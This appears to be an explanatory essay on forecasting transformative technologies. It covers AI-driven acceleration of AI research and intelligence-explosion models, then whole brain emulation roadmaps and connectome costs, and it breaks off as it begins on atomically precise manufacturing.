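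Anthropic's earlier public statements made the acceleration of its research sound smaller than its private ones did. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic privately gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

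### The forecast for 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues estimated that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace on a multiplicative scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, which is close to their estimate. With the same 80% share, METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 would give 1.2 to 2.4, and the figure of 1.4 for all developers would give 1.3.

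This was unlikely under the August model. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the fastest progress, the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 times or more by November 2026 was less than 4%. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

All the authors now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, and he was the most optimistic of them about the pace of progress. The authors reached the new date by several routes:

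| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

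The first four leave out any further speed-up from automation, so a date in 2027 doesn't depend on AI improving itself faster and faster. But they are no more independent than the August methods. Most rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's internal data, and would give later dates if the recent acceleration were closer to 1.4 times.

The earliest date comes from running the model with many sets of inputs and discarding the simulations in which AI was not yet speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. This is a standard way to update a model on new evidence, and it works well if the model is broadly right and only its inputs were uncertain. Here, the outcome had less than a 4% chance under the original model, so the remaining simulations came from a small and extreme part of the distribution. Such an unlikely outcome is also a sign that the model itself may be wrong, in which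 case those simulations may be poor guides to what comes next. A search for the mistake led to no strong conclusions. Also requiring the acceleration to have been 1.2 times in May moved the filtered forecast later.

The inference from faster progress to a SAR is weakest in its assumptions about research taste. In the typical surviving simulation, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited by the AI Futures Project, offer some support for this. Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at research taste, though on tasks with answers that researchers could verify. METR, by contrast, reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

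Other close observers accept the acceleration but not the date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can change the date greatly.

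## How fast AI could speed up its own development

An AI that could do all the work of AI researchers could help build its own successor. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that such a machine would design even better machines, and that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why this might not happen. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and the new AI may not be a good enough researcher to make up for that.

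The balance between these two effects largely determines the length of the takeoff, the period between AI that can automate AI research and AI far beyond human ability. The first part of the loop already exists. In March 2026 AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work on its own, with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August it did 26%, according to company figures cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

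### A model of the feedback loop

Most of the work on this question adapts a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of AI software, often measured by how little computation it needs to reach a given performance. R is the amount of research, and c is a constant. λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the research team stays the same size, the growth rate of A halves every time A doubles.

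While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in step with A, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and fades if λ is less than β. The table shows how long successive doublings of A take when β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

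| Doubling | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Fifth | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth | 1.7 months | 6 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten together | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

At λ = 1.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so each one takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 1 / (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first, which is a little under four years. At λ = 0.8, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before.

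In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could become between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before it reached its limits. Six orders of magnitude is about 20 doublings. At λ = 1.2 these would take 43 of the 46 months, so a limit at that level would stop the acceleration only near its end.

Acceleration can also be very slow. If λ were 1.01, the same calculation would give a total time 145 times as long as the first doubling, or 72 years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues likewise find in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that growth close to the threshold could take decades to become explosive.

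### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, called r or the returns to research. When cumulative research on AI software doubles, the software doubles r times. If r is above 1, growth accelerates once AI does the research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from past progress that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

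Epoch AI's researchers made the most widely used estimates of r. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared software progress with the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% range for language models was 1.1 to 3.2, but the other two ranges, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, included values below 1.

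Ho and Whitfill themselves call the data flawed. Papers on language models leave out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models took from computer vision. They also tried measuring research by the growth of OpenAI's staff (0.85 a year, on a logarithmic scale) and computation (1.3), giving computation two-thirds of the weight. Software efficiency grew by 1.1 on the same scale, so:

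r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

This is just below the threshold, whereas the estimate from papers was well above it.

Chan and colleagues used averages from the first set of estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumed that software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. Under these assumptions, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

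A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Researchers working at the same time tend to duplicate each other's work, which should keep λ at 1 or below. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, β is 0.72 and the tenfold acceleration takes 23 months instead of 17. Chan and colleagues also warn that past software gains may have depended on the rapid growth in computation, so r could be lower if the number of chips stopped growing.

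The standard model treats all research as one quantity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out a stranger implication of this, which is that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates progress in efficiency, which is how much research a chip produces on tasks that AI can already do, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

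In this model, progress can keep accelerating only if improvements in capability and efficiency both have returns above 1. If AI could do half of the tasks, even unlimited copies of it would raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If it could do 90%, the maximum would be about 370-fold. Improving capability without efficiency isn't enough either, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks.

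Tadepalli estimated returns of 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22), using METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. Most of the uncertainty that Tadepalli could trace to a single input came from the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

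Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They calculated that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been around 9% per point. Over a rise of 15 points, that compounds to a 3.6-fold gain in productivity, compared with the 8.1-fold gain required.

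The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it could easily be wrong. It is also compatible with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, because Anthropic is still adding chips and staff. The test is whether progress would keep accelerating without these additions. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

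### Can a shortage of chips hold research back?

The main dispute is over how much the need for experiments would limit the speed-up. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI models have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to a working day. These figures imply about 20 million AI researchers. Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's. But these researchers would have to test their ideas, and a company that gained millions of them overnight would have no more chips for experiments than before.

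Ho and Whitfill calculated how much a fixed supply of computation could reduce the returns to research. AI companies spend roughly two-thirds of their research money on computation and one-third on people. Under a common economic assumption, this split means that research output grows only in proportion to the cube root of the number of researchers. That divides r by three, so estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low to sustain an explosion.

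This assumption still lets additional researchers make up for some of the missing chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computation. Over the past decade, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If the two are easy to substitute, companies should have shifted heavily towards computation. The size of the shift gives the elasticity of substitution, σ. An intelligence explosion remains possible if σ is above 1. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits progress, which can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find.

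Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they found a σ of 2.58, well above the threshold, when they counted raw computation. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

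So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for how companies divide their computation, which was that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company in every year. The second version therefore assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two things it compares. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong.

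The underlying disagreement is whether experiments have to grow along with the models. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. This helps less if companies also use those algorithms to build more powerful models, because testing an idea at full scale still takes the same share of their chips. Researchers can often predict results from much smaller experiments, and AI might get better at this. But small experiments can mislead. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves big training runs much more than small ones.

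The AI Futures Project puts more weight on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. An AI with better taste learns more from the same chips, so the fastest takeoffs in the project's model usually come from improving taste, while coding matters less and less. In other simulations, the takeoff stalls until the company gets more computation.

Software progress might accelerate enormously even if computing power is a bottleneck. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula that economists use for inputs that can't fully replace each other, in this case researchers and computation. Its parameter ρ is more negative when the bottleneck is more severe. If the two inputs have equal weight, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). That maximum is only 4 at ρ = −0.5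 and about 1,000 at −0.1. At −0.2 it is about 30, enough to fit a year of progress into 12 days. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ, so we can't infer much about how fast progress could get from the existence of a bottleneck.

Training time could also limit the speed-up, because large training runs can take three months or more and the formula allows AI to go round the loop faster than that. In the six-month example with λ = 1.2, the sixth doubling already takes only three months. Improving a model after its main training run is quicker, but it is unclear how much progress companies could make that way. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't head towards infinity unless the time for each trip round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, though it could still be faster than exponential.

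### What forecasters expect

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters for the probability of a threefold acceleration, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029 effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years to meet this threshold. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

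The two groups nearly agreed once they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters then gave 18% and the experts 20.5%. The experts barely changed their answer, which is odd because this is the kind of ability that is supposed to drive the acceleration. They gave more than 50% only on the stronger assumption that an expert panel agreed AI could replace human researchers. The medians are fragile because there were so few participants and their answers sometimes differed by orders of magnitude. METR calls the results only suggestive.

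Wave 4 of the LEAP survey, from November and December 2025, also covered AI research, but most of its questions were about indirect signs of acceleration. The median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the test had only 15 problems, and of the five that GPT-5.2 solved, earlier models had between them already solved three. Experts also expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. More chips would ease the hardware bottleneck, but much more slowly than software could improve in an explosion.

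In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year, and a 60% chance within three years. The AI Futures Model gave 26% and 43%. Lifland's three-year figure is higher mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy.

By November 2026, some well-known sceptics had moved towards earlier dates. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". He thought that training AI on tasks with checkable answers would make little sense if human-like learners were close. Eleven months later, AI's success on such tasks was a large part of why he changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the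 best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel starts with mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, but still shows little ability to come up with deep new questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that work and can do without new theory. Many advances in the field also come from persistence and combining known ideas, and AI is good at both.

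The comparison seems right about the kind of thinking involved, but it is weaker on the cost of testing ideas. A computer can check a proof cheaply, while a new training method may need an expensive run before anyone knows whether it works. The hardware dispute is about the same problem, and Patel and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about something similar.

Erdil debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on 27 November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil himself said "10-20%" over the next three years. He thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that software could improve by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and data. His median for full automation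 is 2040.

That is still earlier than Erdil's previous forecast. In 2025 he forecast 2045 or later and didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible, according to the episode description in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

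## Forecasting whole brain emulation

Forecasters of whole brain emulation use an engineering roadmap because they can't extend a trend as they can with AI, where each new model does more than the last. There is no comparable series of partly working human brain emulations. They split the project into the capabilities it needs, measure progress on each, and estimate when each will be ready, taking the latest of these dates as the date for emulation.

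Whole brain emulation needs four capabilities. Researchers must scan a preserved brain finely enough to trace its neurons and their connections. They must also record how neurons behave in living brains, because a wiring map doesn't show this. Finally, they must turn both kinds of data into a working model and run it on a powerful enough computer.

Since all four have to be ready, the whole project is less likely to succeed by a given year than any single part. If each independently had a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of having all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The real figure would be higher, because money and better tools tend to help several parts at once.

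### The 2008 roadmap

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop in Oxford for experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned the workshop's conclusions into a roadmap. It assumes that somewhere between single atoms and whole brain regions there is a level below which the details don't matter, just as an engineer can copy what a computer does without modelling every electron in its chips. If brains have no such level, emulation might be impossible.

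Nobody knew which level that would be, so they listed eleven and estimated how much computation most of them would need. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop chose levels 4 to 6. The table shows these three levels and, for comparison, level 10. The dates are for a computer that costs $1 million and emulates a human brain at normal speed.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year, if ordinary computers set the trend | Year, if supercomputers do |
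|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | When each neuron fires, and the state of its connections | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

At level 5, for example, the model divides the brain into 10¹⁵ compartments. Updating one takes about 1,000 operations, and the computer has to do this 10,000 times a second:

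10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²²

The dates assume that the computing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers, or every 3.7 years for supercomputers. Level 5 needs 10,000 times as much computation as level 4, which is four tenfold increases, so it arrives about 26 years later at the first rate or 15 years later at the second. A project with $1 billion could start 19 or 11 years earlier than the table shows. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is detailed enough.

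The slower trend has held up better. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, reached 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022. The slower trend implies that this budget would buy that speed in 2024, and the faster one implies 2009. AI chips now do lower-precision arithmetic far more cheaply, and that precision might be good enough for simple models of neurons.

But these dates are only for the computer. Sandberg and Bostrom didn't put dates on scanning or modelling, which they thought were harder to forecast. Many industries pay for faster computers, but hardly anyone besides brain researchers needs a machine that can slice and image large amounts of brain tissue. They also judged that the computers of 2008 could already run a fairly coarse emulation of a honey bee, which has about 950,000 neurons. Eighteen years later nobody has emulated a bee, so the obstacle was something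 other than computing power.

### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added guesses for the parts without dates. Sandberg's model, like the AI Futures Model, runs many times with randomly drawn inputs, which is known as the Monte Carlo method. Each of the 100,000 runs went like this:

1. Draw a level of detail from a bell curve centred near level 5, and look up the computation it needs.
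2. Draw a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Draw a future path for computing power per dollar, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of past data. The hardware is ready when the budget buys enough computation.
4. Draw a year within the next thirty in which serious work on scanning whole brains begins.
5. Add the time needed to develop the scanner, from a bell curve centred on ten years.
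6. Starting from the same year, add the time neuroscientists need to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This comes from a much wider distribution.
7. Take the latest of the three dates.

Suppose a run draws level 5 and a budget of $100 million. Emulation then requires a computer that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second per dollar, which the run's hardware curve reaches in, say, 2058. If research begins in 2030, and scanning takes 12 years and the neuroscience 25, those parts are ready in 2042 and 2055. The run gives 2058 as the arrival date because the hardware is ready last.

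Of the runs that produced an emulation, half did so before 2064 and only 2.4% before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg also tried older data on computer prices, and a curve that keeps growing exponentially instead of levelling off.

| Assumption about computing | Median, if emulation arrives | Middle half of runs | Runs in which computers never become powerful enough |
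|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, newer data | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% |
| Levels off, older data | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
| Keeps growing exponentially | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | None |

The medians leave out the runs that failed. With the newer data, 80% of runs succeed, half of them by 2064, so the chance of emulation by that date is 40%. The older data give an earlier median, 2059, but only about a 25% chance of emulation by then. Even these figures assume that neuroscientists eventually succeed, because the model doesn't include the possibility that they fail.

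Robin Hanson objected in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that the S-shaped curve makes computing costs hit a permanent floor too soon. Sandberg's exponential version removes the floor but moves the date of emulation half a century later, because a single exponential fitted to the whole history of computing does not capture the faster progress of recent decades. The choice of curve makes this much difference even though computing is the part of the project with the best data.

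Much less evidence supports the neuroscience inputs. Sandberg says the model mostly combines his own guesses, and that nobody can tell which past projects resemble this one until it is too late for the comparison to be useful. Knowing which part might come last is still useful. If it is hardware, people will see emulated insects and mice long before an emulated human. If it is neuroscience, computers may already have been powerful enough for years when someone makes the crucial discovery, so a project could run large numbers of emulations almost immediately.

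### What would it cost to map a brain?

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviewed what had changed since the roadmap. Mapping has improved the most. Researchers photograph brain slices tens of nanometres thick with an electron microscope, software traces the neurons, and people correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

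The first connectome, of the tiny worm *C. elegans*, took 15 years and appeared in 1986. It cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent maps of larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron, and the report's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), shows the price falling towards $1 by 2030. Multiplying these prices by the number of neurons gives a rough cost for each brain:

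| Price per neuron | Fruit fly (140,000 neurons) | Mouse (70 million) | Human (86 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | $2.3 billion | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $100 | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $140,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |

The summary uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. The mouse connectome would fit its budget at $14 per neuron, but the human one would have to cost no more than about $1.16 per neuron.

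A price of $1 by 2030 looks optimistic. The price halved about every five years between 1986 and 2025, but falling from $100 to $1 in the next five years would mean halving every nine months. A mouse brain also has about eight times as much tissue per neuron as a larval zebrafish brain, and a human brain has even more, so a price based on fish is probably too low for mammals.

The main reason for optimism is that AI is replacing human labour. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that the latest fly map took 44 person-years of work for 166,700 neurons. At the same rate, a mouse would take about 18,000 person-years and a human 23 million. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest AI methods make at least ten times fewer errors of some important kinds, which reduces the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. Imaging a human brain and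 storing the data would still be enormous tasks. The raw images would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives, although compression might reduce that up to 128-fold.

### The shortage of recordings

A connectome shows where signals can go, but researchers need recordings from living animals to learn how strongly each neuron responds and when. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual neurons apart. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Most large recordings track calcium, which rises when a neuron fires. Many take only 1 to 30 readings a second, which is often too slow to separate one signal from the next.

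More money can't easily solve this problem in mammals, because the brain has to survive the measurement, whereas a preserved brain can be imaged for years. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose mapping and recording the brains of small animals, using the data to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and then applying this method to larger brains. Nobody knows how to make these predictions reliably yet.

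This makes Sandberg's results look too dependent on computers, because hardware was the last requirement to be met in most of the runs and the model had no separate step for recording. The 2025 summary lists experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Estimates of the hardware needed are also still rough. On the report's website, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, at least fifty times the figure in the full report. Their estimate for a human brain is about 10¹⁹, close to the roadmap's figure for level 4.

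### The worm that nobody has emulated

Scientists have had the connectome of *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, for forty years, but they still can't reproduce everything the worm does. OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that crawls but, unlike real worms, doesn't yet follow chemical trails, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn. Its developers had to use values from other species for many electrical properties because few people had measured them in the worm. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm added realistic zigzag movement and some basic responses to sensory input.

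Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that helps explain the difficulty. Researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons release chemicals that also affect cells they aren't connected to.

Optimists reply that efforts to emulate the worm have never been properly funded. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and tools for activating chosen worm neurons with light date only from 2005. The worm may also be harder to emulate than its size suggests, because most of its neurons seem to send smoothly varying signals, whereas the standard simple models describe neurons that fire in distinct spikes. These are reasonable explanations for the lack of a worm emulation, but they do little to support an optimistic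 forecast for human emulation. If a lack of recordings held back work on the worm's 300 neurons, it is likely to be a worse problem for the 86 billion in a human brain.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The best-funded simulation projects started with mammals. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and in 2009 he said his team could build a model of the human brain within ten years. By 2015 the project had published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a piece of rat cortex smaller than a cubic millimetre. The team used statistical rules to work out where most of the connections were likely to be, rather than tracing them in an actual rat.

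In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of around €1 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its management and narrow aims, and the project replaced its leadership the following year. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced brain atlases and shared computing tools but no working model of a human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

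Markram's forecast was wrong mainly because he treated a bigger simulation as progress towards an accurate one. Both projects had access to powerful supercomputers but lacked the measurements to fill in their models. Markram was also asking for money at the time, so he had the same incentive as the leaders of AI companies to name an early date. The failure is weaker evidence against the 2008 roadmap, which proposed emulating a worm and an insect before mammals.

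### Flies and mice in 2026

The insect stage now looks much closer. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with 125 million connections. The map includes the nerve cord, which carries commands from the brain to the legs and wings, so researchers can connect a simulated brain to a simulated body.

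Within days people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most did not show a brain taking in information and acting on it. The Beat Saber fly had trained heavily on one song and couldn't play others. Mineault explains that the map gives the number of connections between two neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of each cell. A 2024 fly model gave every neuron the same properties and still predicted some circuits involved in feeding and grooming, so the wiring carries information about behaviour.

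A similar episode had occurred in March, when the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model had over 125,000 neurons and controlled a virtual body. The company itself called it "very much a work-in-progress" in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes a response that the biologist Bing Wen Brunton posted two weeks after the announcement. Her team connected a network based on the worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained it until the body moved. If a network based on a worm's wiring can learn to move a fly's body, realistic movement is poor evidence that a model works like a fly's brain.

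The best map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. Researchers showed a mouse short videos and recorded the activity of its neurons, then mapped more than half a billion connections in the same tissue (Princeton University, 2025). Modellers need structure and activity from the same animal, and a preliminary dataset now combines them for the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. The Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today* reports that the US National Institutes of Health is funding about four years of feasibility work before anyone tries to map a whole mouse brain.

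Brain simulations have grown much faster than brain maps. In November 2025 the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* described a model of the whole mouse cortex at rest. The model has about 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections, according to Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation*. It shows that a supercomputer can handle a model of this size, but it can't be a copy of any particular mouse's cortex, because nobody has mapped a whole one.

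The 2025 summary says that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade and cost a few hundred million dollars or less. In May 2026 the Allen Institute estimated that emulating a fly or zebrafish brain would take three to eight years, which means 2029 to 2034, and that a human brain would take "a few decades". These forecasts are not independent, since one of the report's authors works at the institute. Another author, Philip Shiu, owns shares in Eon.

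Whether the fly forecast comes true will depend on what counts as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal" emulation as one with nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, several cell types and realistic timing. They say that a model could meet this standard without being accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a better test, which is to train an animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. An emulated human would have to pass at least this test.

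### Could AI shorten the path?

Sandberg's model assumes that research continues at roughly its normal pace. But many of the AI forecasts put AGI well before 2064, and AI that could do a neuroscientist's job would speed up that research.

AI would help most with work done on a computer, such as tracing neurons, fitting models to data and finding rules that link a neuron's structure to its behaviour. It would speed up laboratory work less. Suppose emulation needs another 20 years of analysis and 10 years of experiments, one after the other. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster but does not speed up the experiments, the total falls from 30 years to 12. Making the analysis a hundred times faster would save less than two more years.

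More microscopes and robots could also shorten the experiments, if someone funds them. AI might compensate for the shortage of recordings by learning to predict neural activity from brain structure, but it would need examples from real brains to learn from and to check its predictions. AGI could make emulation less attractive to investors, because a company that can use AI for any mental work has less reason to pay for emulated workers. AI is also unlikely to do much to help emulation arrive before AGI, since an AI able to take over most of the neuroscience would already be close to AGI.

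## Forecasting atomically precise manufacturing

Forecasters of atomically precise manufacturing (APM) have to ask whether anyone could ever build it, as well as when, because it has no complete working example. Forecasters of whole brain emulation can point to a working brain. The closest natural example for APM is the ribosome, a molecular machine in living cells that follows genetic instructions to join amino acids into proteins. It shows that molecular machines can build other molecules precisely, but it works in water and can't make diamond or steel.

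### Drexler's proposal

The engineer Eric Drexler brought the idea to a wide audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he imagined swarms of microscopic "assemblers". Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* describes how he later replaced the swarms with a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven. Drexler, who co-founded the institute, set out the physics in a 1992 textbook, *Nanosystems*. The factory would work in three stages:

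1. It sorts and tests simple molecules as they enter a sealed chamber, so that no stray ones get in.
2. Conveyors carry the molecules to tiny arms, which press each one against a chosen spot on the workpiece, where it bonds. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis.
3. Larger arms join the resulting parts into bigger ones, and still larger arms join those, until the product is big enough to see.

In one of Drexler's designs for the second stage, a tool pushes a reactive carbon group into a bond on the workpiece. It then twists 90 degrees to break one of the bonds between the group and the tool, and pulls away to break the other. The arms must be stiff because heat keeps every atom vibrating, and a floppy arm would often miss. Drexler aimed for a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a small atom.

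The factory would also need an enormous number of arms. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single tip placing one atom per second would take more than a billion billion years. Drexler argued that machine parts a million times smaller can move a million times as often. He proposed arms that perform a million operations a second and a factory that makes a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. If each operation adds one atom, the factory needs:

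5 × 10²⁵ / (10⁶ × 10⁴) = 5 × 10¹⁵ arms

The arm in *Nanosystems* has about 4 million atoms, according to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024). If the arms were mostly carbon, all of them together would weigh less than half a gram, and each would place its own weight in atoms every four seconds. This speed is why Drexler thought a factory could build a copy of itself within hours, even though the rest of the factory would weigh far more than the arms.

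### Smalley's objections

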